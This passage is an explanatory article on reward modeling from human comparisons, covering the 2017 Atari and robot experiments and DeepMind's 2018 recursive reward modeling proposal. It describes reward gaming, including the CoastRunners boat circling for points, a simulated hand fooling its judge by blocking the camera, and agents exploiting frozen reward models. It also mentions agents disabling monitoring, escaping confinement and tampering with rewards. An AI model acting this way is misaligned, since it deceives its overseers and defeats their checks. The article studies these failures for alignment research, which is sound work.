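# Reward modeling from human comparisons, and which parts of the 2017–2018 proposal carried over to language models

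## Why rewards are hard to write down, and what was proposed before language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare two examples of the system's behaviour and pick the better one. A second network learns to predict their choices, and the system is then trained to score well on those predictions. Companies now use RLHF to turn language models into chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, but researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it in 2017 on video games and simulated robots. In 2018, a DeepMind group proposed an entire approach to AI alignment based on this method. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to behave as their users intend. People in the field often call this the most successful alignment proposal from the years before language models, though that depends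 a good deal on what counts as success.

### Reinforcement learning and the reward function

In reinforcement learning a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation (the pixels of a game screen, say), takes an action (a joystick move) and gets back a number, the reward. The rule that produces this number is the reward function. The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy, nowadays usually a neural network that takes in the observation and puts out a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the policy so that the total reward goes up. The total normally gives later rewards less weight, so the algorithm looks for the policy π with the highest value of

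$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h\, r(s_h)\right]$$

where r(s_h) is the reward at step h, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and the expectation averages over chance.

Only the reward in this setup carries information about what the task is for. This is not a problem in chess, where the rules determine who has won, but most tasks have no such rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg, where someone would have to express "well scrambled" as a function of the robot's sensor readings.

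Even a game's own score can reward the wrong behavior. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Human players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would still be a good enough measure of racing performance. Their agent ended up circling in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

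The learning algorithm had worked correctly. DeepMind (2020) later described the targets as a shaping reward, extra reward along the way that makes a task easier to learn, and pointed out that such rewards can change which policy is best. Here, racing was no longer the best way to earn points. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, deliberately reproduced this gap between the reward and the intended goal. In some of the environments, the designers grade the agent by a performance function that it never sees. Two standard agents learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did badly on the performance function, as the designers expected, because neither agent could tell the two apart.

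In its post, OpenAI listed alternatives to writing a better rule for the boat: imitating human players, carrying over a "common sense" reward from many similar games, and using human feedback on the agent's attempts. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the circling.

### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

A reward model is a network that learns a reward function from people's judgements. The agent then trains on the network's output instead of a hand-written rule. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), the DeepMind proposal, describes this as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it. The reward model learns the goal from people, and reinforcement learning finds the behaviour. People only have to recognise good behaviour, even if they could not produce it themselves.

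Judges could give each behaviour a mark out of ten, but Christiano and colleagues found that people in some domains find it easier to say which of two clips is better, and that the answers are just as useful. Reinforcement learning still needs a number. The bridge from comparisons to numbers is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each option a score r. The probability that a judge prefers A to B is then

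$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the probability that A is preferred is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73 percent. A gap of 0 gives 50 percent, a gap of 2 gives 88 percent and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, using the difference between two players' ratings to calculate the chance that one beats the other.

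In training, the choices are known and the scores are not, so the algorithm adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the judge's choice. With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the penalty is 0.31 if the judge picks A and 1.31 if the judge picks B, and in the second case the update pulls the scores together or reverses them. If judges saw the same pair a hundred times and chose A in 73 of them, the gap between the scores would settle near 1. In practice they hardly ever see a pair twice, so the network has to generalise from similar pairs. A video clip's score is the sum of the predicted rewards at each moment in it, so a judgment about a whole clip also gives the network some information about single frames.

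The plain formula predicts almost no mistakes when the gap in reward is wide, but people sometimes misjudge or misclick however wide it is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the judge answers at random 10 percent of the time, which caps the predicted preference at 95 percent.

Comparisons determine the scores only up to an added constant. Adding 100 to both scores in the example gives 102 and 101, and the predicted probability is still 73 percent, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores. Where judges only compare answers to the same question, as they do with language models, the constant can even differ between questions, so an answer that scores 7 on one may be worse than an answer that scores 3 on another. In games, adding a fixed amount to the reward at every step changes no comparison between clips of equal length, but if the game can end early, the agent may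 learn to prolong it when the amount is positive or end it at once when the amount is negative. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to an average of zero before the agent trained on them, which sets the constant by convention.

The formula also cannot represent circular preferences. Suppose three judges rank three answers, one in the order A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Each judge is consistent, but two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. No three scores can reproduce this, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C. The formula's best fit to the pooled votes gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50 percent for every pair.

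Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, tested this on circular preference data and found that a Bradley–Terry reward model did no better than guessing. Their alternative, which describes each answer by a list of numbers instead of one, predicted the circular preferences almost perfectly. Networks that read two answers side by side can also represent circular preferences, but they need 45 paired readings to rank ten answers, compared with ten single scores. The single score is still the standard, according to Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*. They added a circular component to it, which improved one small model's result on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, by 1.23 percent. This small gain suggests that circular preferences are not the main limit on ordinary reward models. Disagreement may matter more. Lambert, Gilbert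 and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, put the agreement between reward models and human judges at roughly 60 to 75 percent.

### Learning from human judgement before 2017

Learning from human ratings or rankings predates 2017, and Christiano and colleagues cited some ten earlier papers on it. One older line of work used approval instead of comparison. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had people watch an agent and press one key for good and another for bad. Their system, TAMER, learned to predict the key presses and chose whichever action had the highest predicted approval at that moment. It did not add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already taken the consequences into account. Nine people trained it to play Tetris, and by the third game it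 cleared about 66 lines per game, when most other methods had barely begun to learn. The best automatic methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games.

The use of comparisons began in robotics. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) developed *APRIL* with robot swarms in mind, where an expert can neither write a reward for an individual robot nor demonstrate what it should do. The agent shows the expert one new attempt at a time, and the expert says whether it is better than the best so far. The agent uses these answers to estimate what the expert values, then picks the next attempt partly for what the answer would reveal. On a toy driving problem and a simulated cancer treatment, about 15 answers were enough to match a method that started from an expert's demonstration. The expert in these tests was a program that ranked attempts by a fixed rule.

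Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, reduced how much the judge had to watch. Their program showed two brief stretches of behaviour from the same starting point and asked which was closer to the target. In the same kind of driving problem, the program needed more than 500 random questions to do as well as it did with 50 selected for their likely effect on its estimate of the target. Selection helped only slightly in two of the four tasks, and the judge was again simulated.

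Judges also make mistakes, so the method in *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) estimates the user's reliability. In simulation, underestimating it led to more mistakes, because the program kept showing pairs that were hard to tell apart. The method was also used to teach Nao, a small humanoid robot, to reach a target pose such as a raised hand. This took 10 rounds of feedback in a version with 13 possible states and 24 rounds in a version with 20.

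These were small problems, and the comparison methods mostly relied on features researchers had designed by hand. Christiano and colleagues followed the same basic approach as Akrour's group and largely took their way of asking questions from Wilson's group. They contributed scale, using deep networks and real, non-expert judges on Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of moving parts. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group but needed less than ten times as much human time, because each clip lasted only a second or two.

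### The other bets of 2016–2018

A "bet" here means a choice of research direction made before anyone knew that general-purpose AI would grow out of language models. Leike and colleagues wrote that success was not guaranteed. They pictured the future system as a reinforcement learning agent because they thought nearly every valuable task on a computer could be framed as a reinforcement learning problem. Other researchers chose different directions.

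Some researchers proposed learning from demonstrations. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) explain in their survey, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, that imitation in its simplest form copies the demonstrator's action in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning instead works out which reward function would explain the demonstrations, then trains an agent on it. Both need someone who can perform the task, which is difficult when the task is controlling a robot with many joints and a non-human shape. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning treats the problem as a game in which a human and a robot both try to maximise the human's reward function, but only the human knows what it is. Christiano and colleagues regarded their method as a special case in which the human can only state a preference.

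Debate and iterated amplification, both proposed in 2018, were meant for questions too hard for a person to judge alone. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, in the hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending it. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of a model and combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, and the cycle repeats. The recursive part of the DeepMind proposal had the same purpose.

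Formal work on agents, much of it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to establish mathematically how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions before anyone built a powerful one. Research on the off-switch problem sought agents with no incentive to prevent or cause their own shutdown. Side-effect measures penalised an agent for changes to its surroundings that its task did not require, especially irreversible ones. Leike and colleagues hoped such special remedies would be unnecessary, because a reward model that had learned the user's intentions accurately enough would already give such behaviour a low reward.

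### The stages of language-model training

Developers of language models begin with pretraining, in which they train a network on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting base model can continue almost any text, but it is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions of the same sort. Supervised fine-tuning applies imitation learning to text by training the base model further on example answers, so that it learns to reply in the same manner.

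In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is the policy, the text so far is the observation, and the next token is the action. The reward model is commonly a base model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Lambert and colleagues note that this number arrives only once the answer is complete, and that later tokens count as much as earlier ones. The problem therefore reduces to one choice and one reward, which is much simpler than steering a boat through a race.

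The agents of 2017 started from random weights, without pretraining, and their only information about the goal came from human comparisons.

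## The 2017 experiment with games and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues had to remove other clues about the task so that the agent would learn it only from comparisons. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens, because a network could have learned to read its reward from the image. They also stopped signalling to the agent that a game had ended or a robot had fallen over, because they had found that such signals reveal part of the task.

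### The training loop

Three processes ran at the same time, without waiting for one another. In the first, the policy played the game or moved the robot, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more of the reward that the current reward model predicted. In the second, a person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of this behavior and chose the better clip in each pair. The third kept refitting the reward model to these choices (for Atari, the latest 3,000) and passed each new version to the first. Because the reward kept changing while the policy trained on it, the researchers chose policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly and had handled changing rewards in earlier work.

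Most of the judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. Their instructions were to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. They also received a line or two of guidance for each task, and they played each Atari game for five minutes before judging it. Judges took three to five seconds per comparison on average. They could also call a tie, which counted as half a vote for each clip, or click "can't tell", which discarded the pair.

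The first 500 Atari comparisons showed an untrained policy acting at random. After that, the rate of new comparisons fell steadily but never reached zero, because an improving policy keeps reaching situations that no judge has seen.

The reward model was an ensemble of three networks. Each trained on a different random resampling of the comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry formula with an allowance for 10 percent random answers, and the program averaged their rescaled outputs. To choose which clips to compare, the program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed the judge those for which the networks' predictions differed most. If the networks predicted a 90, 50 and 10 percent chance that a person would prefer the left clip, that pair would go to the judge ahead of one where all three predicted 50 percent, since agreement on 50 percent may just mean that the clips are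 equally good.

### Results

Every benchmark task had a true reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to grade it. They compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning trained on the true reward. They also ran the method with a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, to distinguish the method's limits from human error.

The robot tasks were eight standard problems in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, ranging from balancing a pendulum to making a four-legged "Ant" walk. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward. With 1,400 simulated answers, it did slightly better, perhaps because the reward model also gave credit to behaviour that usually comes just before success. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. The human results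 are weaker evidence than the simulated ones because each comes from a single run, and one of the researchers did the judging for two of the eight tasks.

The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. With simulated answers, the agent came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, but not on Space Invaders or Breakout. Human answers usually worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. On Qbert, the agent trained with human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. On Breakout, the agent trained with simulated answers reached a score of 20, or 50 with enough labels. Christiano and colleagues counted this as substantial improvement, but Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, that the system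 "failed to work at all" on these two games.

On Ant, the robot learned better from people's judgments than from the simulated judge's. The contractors had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped it learn to walk. The hand-written reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. In the racing game Enduro, an agent trained on human judgments did much better than the same algorithm trained on the game's score. An agent that presses buttons at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so the score gives it almost nothing to learn from, whereas the judges favoured any progress towards overtaking. In both cases people were supplying a shaping reward, which helped here, although the same kind of extra reward had sent the CoastRunners boat in circles.

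The researchers also taught behaviours that had no reward function. Hopper, a one-legged robot, learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy practised for about 70 simulated hours in the background. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and the resulting flip was less elegant. With 800 comparisons a two-legged robot learned to run on one leg, and with about 1,300 an Enduro agent learned to drive level with other cars instead of passing them. The evidence for these behaviours is a set of videos, and the researchers gave the feedback themselves.

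OpenAI also reported a different kind of failure. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to the judge to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to see. More comparisons from the same camera would probably not have helped, because the hand would still have fooled the judge.

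### Which parts mattered

To find out what each part of the method contributed, Christiano and colleagues removed the parts one at a time, using simulated answers. The most damaging change was to collect all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, so the same volley repeated endlessly. Leike, Martic and Legg explained that the policy goes on exploring after feedback stops, and the reward model has to estimate the value of situations that no one has judged. If some of its estimates are too high, training pushes the policy towards those situations. When comparisons continue during training, a judge soon sees the odd behaviour and marks it down.

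Choosing questions by disagreement helped the method much less. On some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random, and the researchers called it a crude approximation to asking the most valuable question. Question selection is still a research topic, and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares active with random selection on 12 simulated tasks.

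The evidence for comparisons over numerical scores was mixed. On the robot tasks, a reward model fitted to comparisons worked much better than one fitted to the true total reward of each clip, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, where the researchers reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither was consistently better. Comparing clips worked clearly better than comparing single frames, though the researchers tested this only on the robot tasks. Longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame, and with very short clips people spent most of their time working out what was happening. The researchers chose the shortest length at which judging time started to grow in proportion to the length of the clip.

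### What the feedback cost

An Atari run lasted 50 million steps. At 15 steps a second, that is more than 900 hours of play, and a person who rewarded the agent directly would have to watch all of it. The 5,500 comparisons contain at most 275,000 steps, around half a percent of the total, and took about five hours to answer. The reward model supplied the reward for the rest. This works because a simulator can produce far more play than a person can watch, and a network trained on a small number of human judgements can score any amount of it. The reduction in human effort is nearly two hundredfold when measured in hours of watching and several thousandfold when measured in number of judgements. Christiano and colleagues put it at roughly three orders of magnitude.

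"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing, for a day on a rented machine with one graphics processor, and about $36 in labour, for five hours at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were already close, the paper argued that there was little to gain from cutting the number of labels further.

### Adding demonstrations

An agent cannot learn from comparisons about things it never does. If a policy that acts at random never reaches the interesting parts of a game, the judge sees only pairs of dull clips. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) addressed this by first training the agent to imitate a few recorded games by a professional game tester, then improving it through up to 6,800 comparisons per game. In most runs, a simulated judge gave the answers.

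In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that require long exploration, the agent made no progress when trained on comparisons alone. With demonstrations, it learned to play both, and across the nine games demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine. The table gives average scores for the tester, the agent trained on the learned reward, and a similar agent trained on the game's own score. The learned reward was also trained on automatically generated comparisons that ranked the tester's clips above the agent's early ones.

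| Game | Tester | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues claimed superhuman play for Pong and Enduro. The human score was easy to beat in Pong, where the tester lost by eight points on average. Scores also depended heavily on the reinforcement learning algorithm. Without demonstrations, their agent reached 1,600 in Enduro, where the 2017 agent had scored zero with simulated answers, but only 3,000 in Beamrider, where the 2017 agent had reached 10,000. So a poor score in these experiments does not necessarily mean the reward model was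 poor.

In their most important test, the researchers took the finished reward model from the best run of each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although the model had already learned what good play looks like, in no game did the new agent do significantly better than the original one, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. It found loopholes in the reward model, so the predicted reward climbed while the true score collapsed. The original agent had avoided lasting trouble because new comparisons corrected the model whenever the agent began to exploit a loophole. The researchers saw persistent exploitation only when the model was frozen. Together with the Pong volleys, this is good evidence that a reward model is reliable only near the behaviour it has recently seen judged, at least for small networks trained from scratch on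 a few thousand labels.

Human judges helped less here than they had in 2017. They beat the simulated judge only in Beamrider and did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. This was partly because they mislabelled 5 to 10 percent of pairs, which is about the error rate implied by the 2017 allowance for random answers, since half of those are right by luck. The judges also shaped the reward again, which had helped in Enduro but did harm in these three games. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, which the game itself does not punish, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they valued hitting the ball above scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and collecting an easy hit after the restart.

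Ibarz and colleagues dropped the ensemble because choosing questions by its members' disagreement was no better than choosing at random and slowed training. They also tried building the reward model with parts of a network already trained to recognise images, since it otherwise had to learn to process images from a few thousand comparisons. This helped slightly in a few games.

### Robot control in 2026

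Robotics researchers still use the method, though rarely in its 2017 form. Some have revisited how the reward model divides a clip's score among its steps. A comparison constrains only the total, which many different divisions could produce, but the policy trains on the reward at each step. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) avoids this division. It fits an advantage function, which estimates how much better an action is than the usual one in that situation, and adds it up over a whole segment of behaviour. The policy then imitates recorded segments, with exponentially more weight on those with higher totals.

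On ten simulated tasks for a robot arm, with 500 comparisons from a simulated expert, PAWS succeeded 78 percent of the time, compared with 73.5 percent for the best competing method and 57 percent for plain imitation. When Taranovic and colleagues used the same kind of advantage function step by step, success fell to between 63 and 67 percent. In a small test with ten human judges, PAWS led clearly at opening a door and only narrowly at pressing a button. PAWS keeps the policy where the learned scores can be trusted by limiting how far the policy can move from the recorded behaviour, rather than by collecting new labels during training.

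*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) drops the reward model. Its algorithm uses a judge's answers to estimate how much better one segment is than another, and shifts the policy's action probabilities accordingly. On three simulated robots, it beat other methods without a reward model when episodes were long. The experiments did not include a method with a reward model, so they don't show which approach is better. But using a reward model can take far fewer answers. The simulated judge in *SP3O* answered every question 50 times, and with episodes of 1,000 steps and segments of 50, a full run works out at about 4.5 million answers, compared with the 700 that Christiano and colleagues used. Assmus and colleagues accept that their method only suits settings where feedback is easy to get.

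Practice is slower on real robots than in a simulator, which can run seventy hours of backflips quickly. On-policy algorithms, including those used in 2017, learn only from the current policy's fresh attempts. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) consider such algorithms too wasteful for physical robots. Their robot arm instead starts from demonstrations and reuses old attempts, though it keeps the 2017 loop of acting, collecting new comparisons and refitting.

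Judges compare two complete attempts on criteria they name themselves, such as speed, care or hygiene, instead of giving one overall verdict. An overall verdict is hard to give when one attempt drops the toast and the other picks it up with the gripper instead of the spatula. Across four real tasks, including folding shorts and setting a table, comparing by criteria improved performance by 38 percentage points over the next best method, with 20 trials per method. In a simulated sorting task, it did only slightly better than single verdicts (84 percent against 79), but both did far better than methods that learned only from success or failure, which stayed below 20 percent.

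Other projects keep the learned reward but change the source of the judgements. *How to Peel with a Knife* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses one expert's scores instead of comparisons to improve a robot that peels fruit and vegetables. *OHP-RL* (2026) derives preferences from the moments when a person steps in to correct the robot. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a model trained on images and text provides the judgements, while the reward model and the policy still take turns updating.

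The largest of these efforts, *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), hardly needs human judges. The team trained a general reward model on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot. They generated the comparisons automatically, for example by ranking a successful attempt above a failed one, or a video played forwards above the same video partly rewound. Robots trained with this reward model succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those trained with the best alternatives. The team built it on a four-billion-parameter vision-language model already trained on images and text, so it did not have to learn to process images from these comparisons.

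## The 2018 proposal for recursive reward modeling

By late 2018, researchers had used reward modeling on Atari games and simulated robots, where a person can usually tell good behaviour from bad by watching a clip for a second or two. Leike and colleagues wanted to extend it to tasks like software engineering or running a business. A short clip is little help in judging such work, and for some tasks even an expert with plenty of time could not judge the result alone. They reported no new experiments in their paper, but argued that the method could work for such tasks if certain assumptions held, and described the obstacles they expected.

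### Requirements and assumptions

The DeepMind group wanted a solution to alignment to be scalable, economical and pragmatic. A scalable solution keeps working as agents reach superhuman performance on many kinds of task. The solution also has to be economical because developers have a reason to build unaligned agents if aligned ones cost more or perform worse. By pragmatic, Leike and colleagues meant a minimal viable product that need not solve every safety problem. They compared this to physicists being able to fly to the moon without having unified gravity with the other forces. They asked only for enough trust to say confidently that a new system is more aligned than current ones.

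That is a weak standard for a superhuman agent, and it fits poorly with the demand for scalability. Jan Leike, the lead author, later relaxed that demand, writing in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that recursive reward modeling would not scale indefinitely and only had to scale far enough to supervise AI systems doing alignment research.

One of the proposal's two assumptions is that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues reasoned that most people learn what others want, and that neural networks have learned other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, from enough labelled examples. Some intentions may have no exact definition, in which case learning them is the only option. But reward modeling is harder than telling cats from dogs, because an agent is trained to find whatever the reward model scores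 highest, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake. Leike acknowledged this in 2022, writing that learning a fuzzy goal should be possible in theory but that optimising against one might not work well in practice.

The other assumption is that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. "Easier" can mean less labour or fewer insights. If this is true, people can train agents to do things they cannot do themselves. Leike and colleagues named yes-or-no questions as an exception, since checking a one-word answer may take as much work as finding it. They thought the assumption would hold if the user also asked for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to produce.

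In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike supported this assumption with figures from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes at least about 1,000 hours and four reviews take about 12 hours in total, yet separate committees of reviewers agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 percent of the time. Agreement is weaker evidence than accuracy, because reviewers may share blind spots. Leike also gave counterexamples. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether a string of data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard. More worryingly for alignment, deliberately hiding a flaw in code can make the code much harder to evaluate, especially if the reviewer cannot safely run it.

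### What to achieve and how to achieve it

Separating the reward model from the policy means that the user does not have to work out which of an agent's many actions led to a good result, a difficulty known as credit assignment. In Go, a player may win without anyone knowing which moves were responsible. Leike and colleagues left this problem to reinforcement learning, partly because that allows the agent to find solutions no person would have suggested. Their example was Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol and which turned the game in AlphaGo's favour.

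A separate reward model also makes failures easier to diagnose. Researchers can test it on human judgements it has not seen to find out whether the agent learned the wrong goal or failed to pursue the right one. They can switch to a better reinforcement learning algorithm without teaching the goal again.

Rohin Shah was less sure about the separation. In the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research, Shah accepted that a learned reward might be easier to inspect than learned behaviour and might need less human labour. But learned rewards often fail to generalise too, and people find reward functions unintuitive to work with. Shah suspected that if agents could work with natural language, it would be better not to translate it into a reward function to optimise.

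### One agent and one user

Leike and colleagues described alignment as the problem of an agent acting in an environment that supplies no reward. The agent learns about the goal only from the user, who may give demonstrations, comparisons, scores or other information. A solution is any policy that behaves as the user intends.

Leike explained the focus on agents in an interview with the Future of Life Institute, *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). He said people would want systems that do things in the world, and that even looking something up and writing an email about it is a sequence of decisions. He contrasted this with work at OpenAI and at Ought, a research organisation, which focused on answering questions and fine-tuning language models. Researchers dropped much of the agent framing when they applied reward modeling to text.

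Besides causing off-switch and side-effect problems, a badly chosen reward could give such an agent incentives to cheat when no one is supervising it, disable the monitoring, break out of its confinement, or create other agents, possibly unaligned, to help it.

To support their hope that one accurate reward model would deal with all of these, Leike and colleagues gave a short proof that a suitable reward function exists. Let H be the set of histories (sequences of actions and observations) in which the agent behaves as intended and avoids all these problems. Every few steps, give the agent the reward

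$$r(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the history } h \text{ is in } H \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If H is not empty, an agent that maximises this reward behaves as intended. The proof is valid but has limited practical use, because nobody can write down H. The group accepted that in practice the reward model must also be large enough to represent r, learn it from a reasonable amount of data and generalise correctly, and that the agent must then learn to do what r rewards.

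Reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process that computes its reward, fits this scheme less well. Super Mario World, for example, lets players run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory give itself a higher score. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Leike listed tampering alongside the off-switch and side-effect problems as things to solve all at once. The 2018 paper is more cautious, since a more accurate reward model doesn't help if the agent bypasses it. Leike and colleagues suggested securing the software and hardware, or using agents that plan ahead and judge each possible future by their current reward model. Such an agent gains nothing by rewriting the model, because it judges the outcome of the rewrite by the current version.

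The proposal also leaves out whose preferences an agent should follow, how to combine the preferences of several people, and when an agent should disobey. Wei Dai, commenting on Vika's *New safety research agenda* (2018), the forum post that announced the paper, objected that even a single user's judgement is not a safe guide. People's judgement is reliable only in a limited range of situations, and a powerful AI system could change the user's surroundings so much that they fall outside that range. Leike replied that the problem was important but out of scope. Dai answered with a thought experiment about a user whose preferences make sense in familiar situations and are random everywhere else. An agent that satisfies the random preferences would count as aligned under a simple definition, though few people would want to call it aligned. This is a serious objection to the definition, which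 takes the user's intentions as given.

### How the recursion works

People cannot judge some outcomes unaided because the material is too technical (machine code), too complex (a folded protein) or too slow to show its effects (a new gene released into an ecosystem). Leike and colleagues proposed that agents already trained by reward modeling should help with the judging:

1. The user trains agent A₁ on a task simple enough to judge alone.
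2. A₁ helps the user evaluate what a second agent, A₂, does on a harder task. The user's assisted judgements train a reward model, and A₂ trains on that.
3. A₂ helps the user evaluate A₃, and so on. In general, agent Aₖ₋₁ helps the user evaluate agent Aₖ.

The helper might summarise a large amount of data, look up background information, inspect the other agent's internal workings or solve a sub-problem the user gives it. Its task has to be simpler and narrower than the one it helps to judge, or the user gains nothing. The idea is easier to follow if the agents are trained one after another, but the group thought training them together might work better, perhaps even as copies of one model.

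The main example in the 2018 proposal is an agent that writes fantasy novels. To compare two novels, the user would have to read both. At ten hours a novel, the 5,500 comparisons that an Atari agent needed in 2017 would take 110,000 hours of reading instead of five hours of watching clips. So the user trains helpers to summarise the plot, check spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do it. The user then compares the novels using the helpers' reports.

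The reports have to cover everything the user cares about, because training may push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. If no helper checks for plagiarism, for example, the novelist may learn to copy. Leike and colleagues suggested that one agent could propose how to divide up an evaluation while another looks for aspects the division leaves out. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Leike expected human experts to make these divisions for the first three to five levels of recursion, and expected agents to take over only in the very distant future.

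In the interview, Leike also explained how the levels fit together, using the example of an agent that designs computer chips. Its plans are too complicated for even an expert to follow, so one helper reports on the chip's speed and another on how hot it gets. If the report on heat is also hard to judge, its evaluation is split up again, until a person can judge every remaining task directly. Training starts with these bottom tasks and works upwards. A single reward model then learns to predict the verdict of the whole tree of people and helpers, because consulting the tree about everything the main agent does would take too long.

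The scheme is a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modeling where the original used imitation. Paul Christiano, who proposed iterated amplification, confirmed this in the comments on Vika's post and added that the DeepMind group seemed to have arrived at the scheme mostly independently. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah found it less recursive than amplification or debate. Those methods break an argument into smaller arguments of the same kind, but judging a novel is a different kind of task from writing one. Shah also doubted that the scheme could handle slow tasks. An agent that teaches mathematics to children produces nothing to evaluate for days or months, and helpers can speed up only the evaluation.

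### Induction, quantifiers and errors

Leike and colleagues compared their argument for the recursion to proof by induction, which shows that a statement holds for the number 1 and that whenever it holds for one number, it holds for the next. In their argument, A₁ is aligned because the user can judge its behaviour directly. If Aₖ₋₁ is aligned, its help allows the user to judge Aₖ correctly, and reward modeling then makes Aₖ aligned too. So every agent in the chain is aligned, however capable it is.

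The group also used an analogy with logic to estimate the range of tasks the recursion could cover. In ordinary reward modeling, the agent looks for a behaviour x that passes the user's check φ. A logician would write this as ∃x φ(x), "there is an x that passes". A classic example is finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. The search may take exponentially long, but anyone can quickly check a proposed route.

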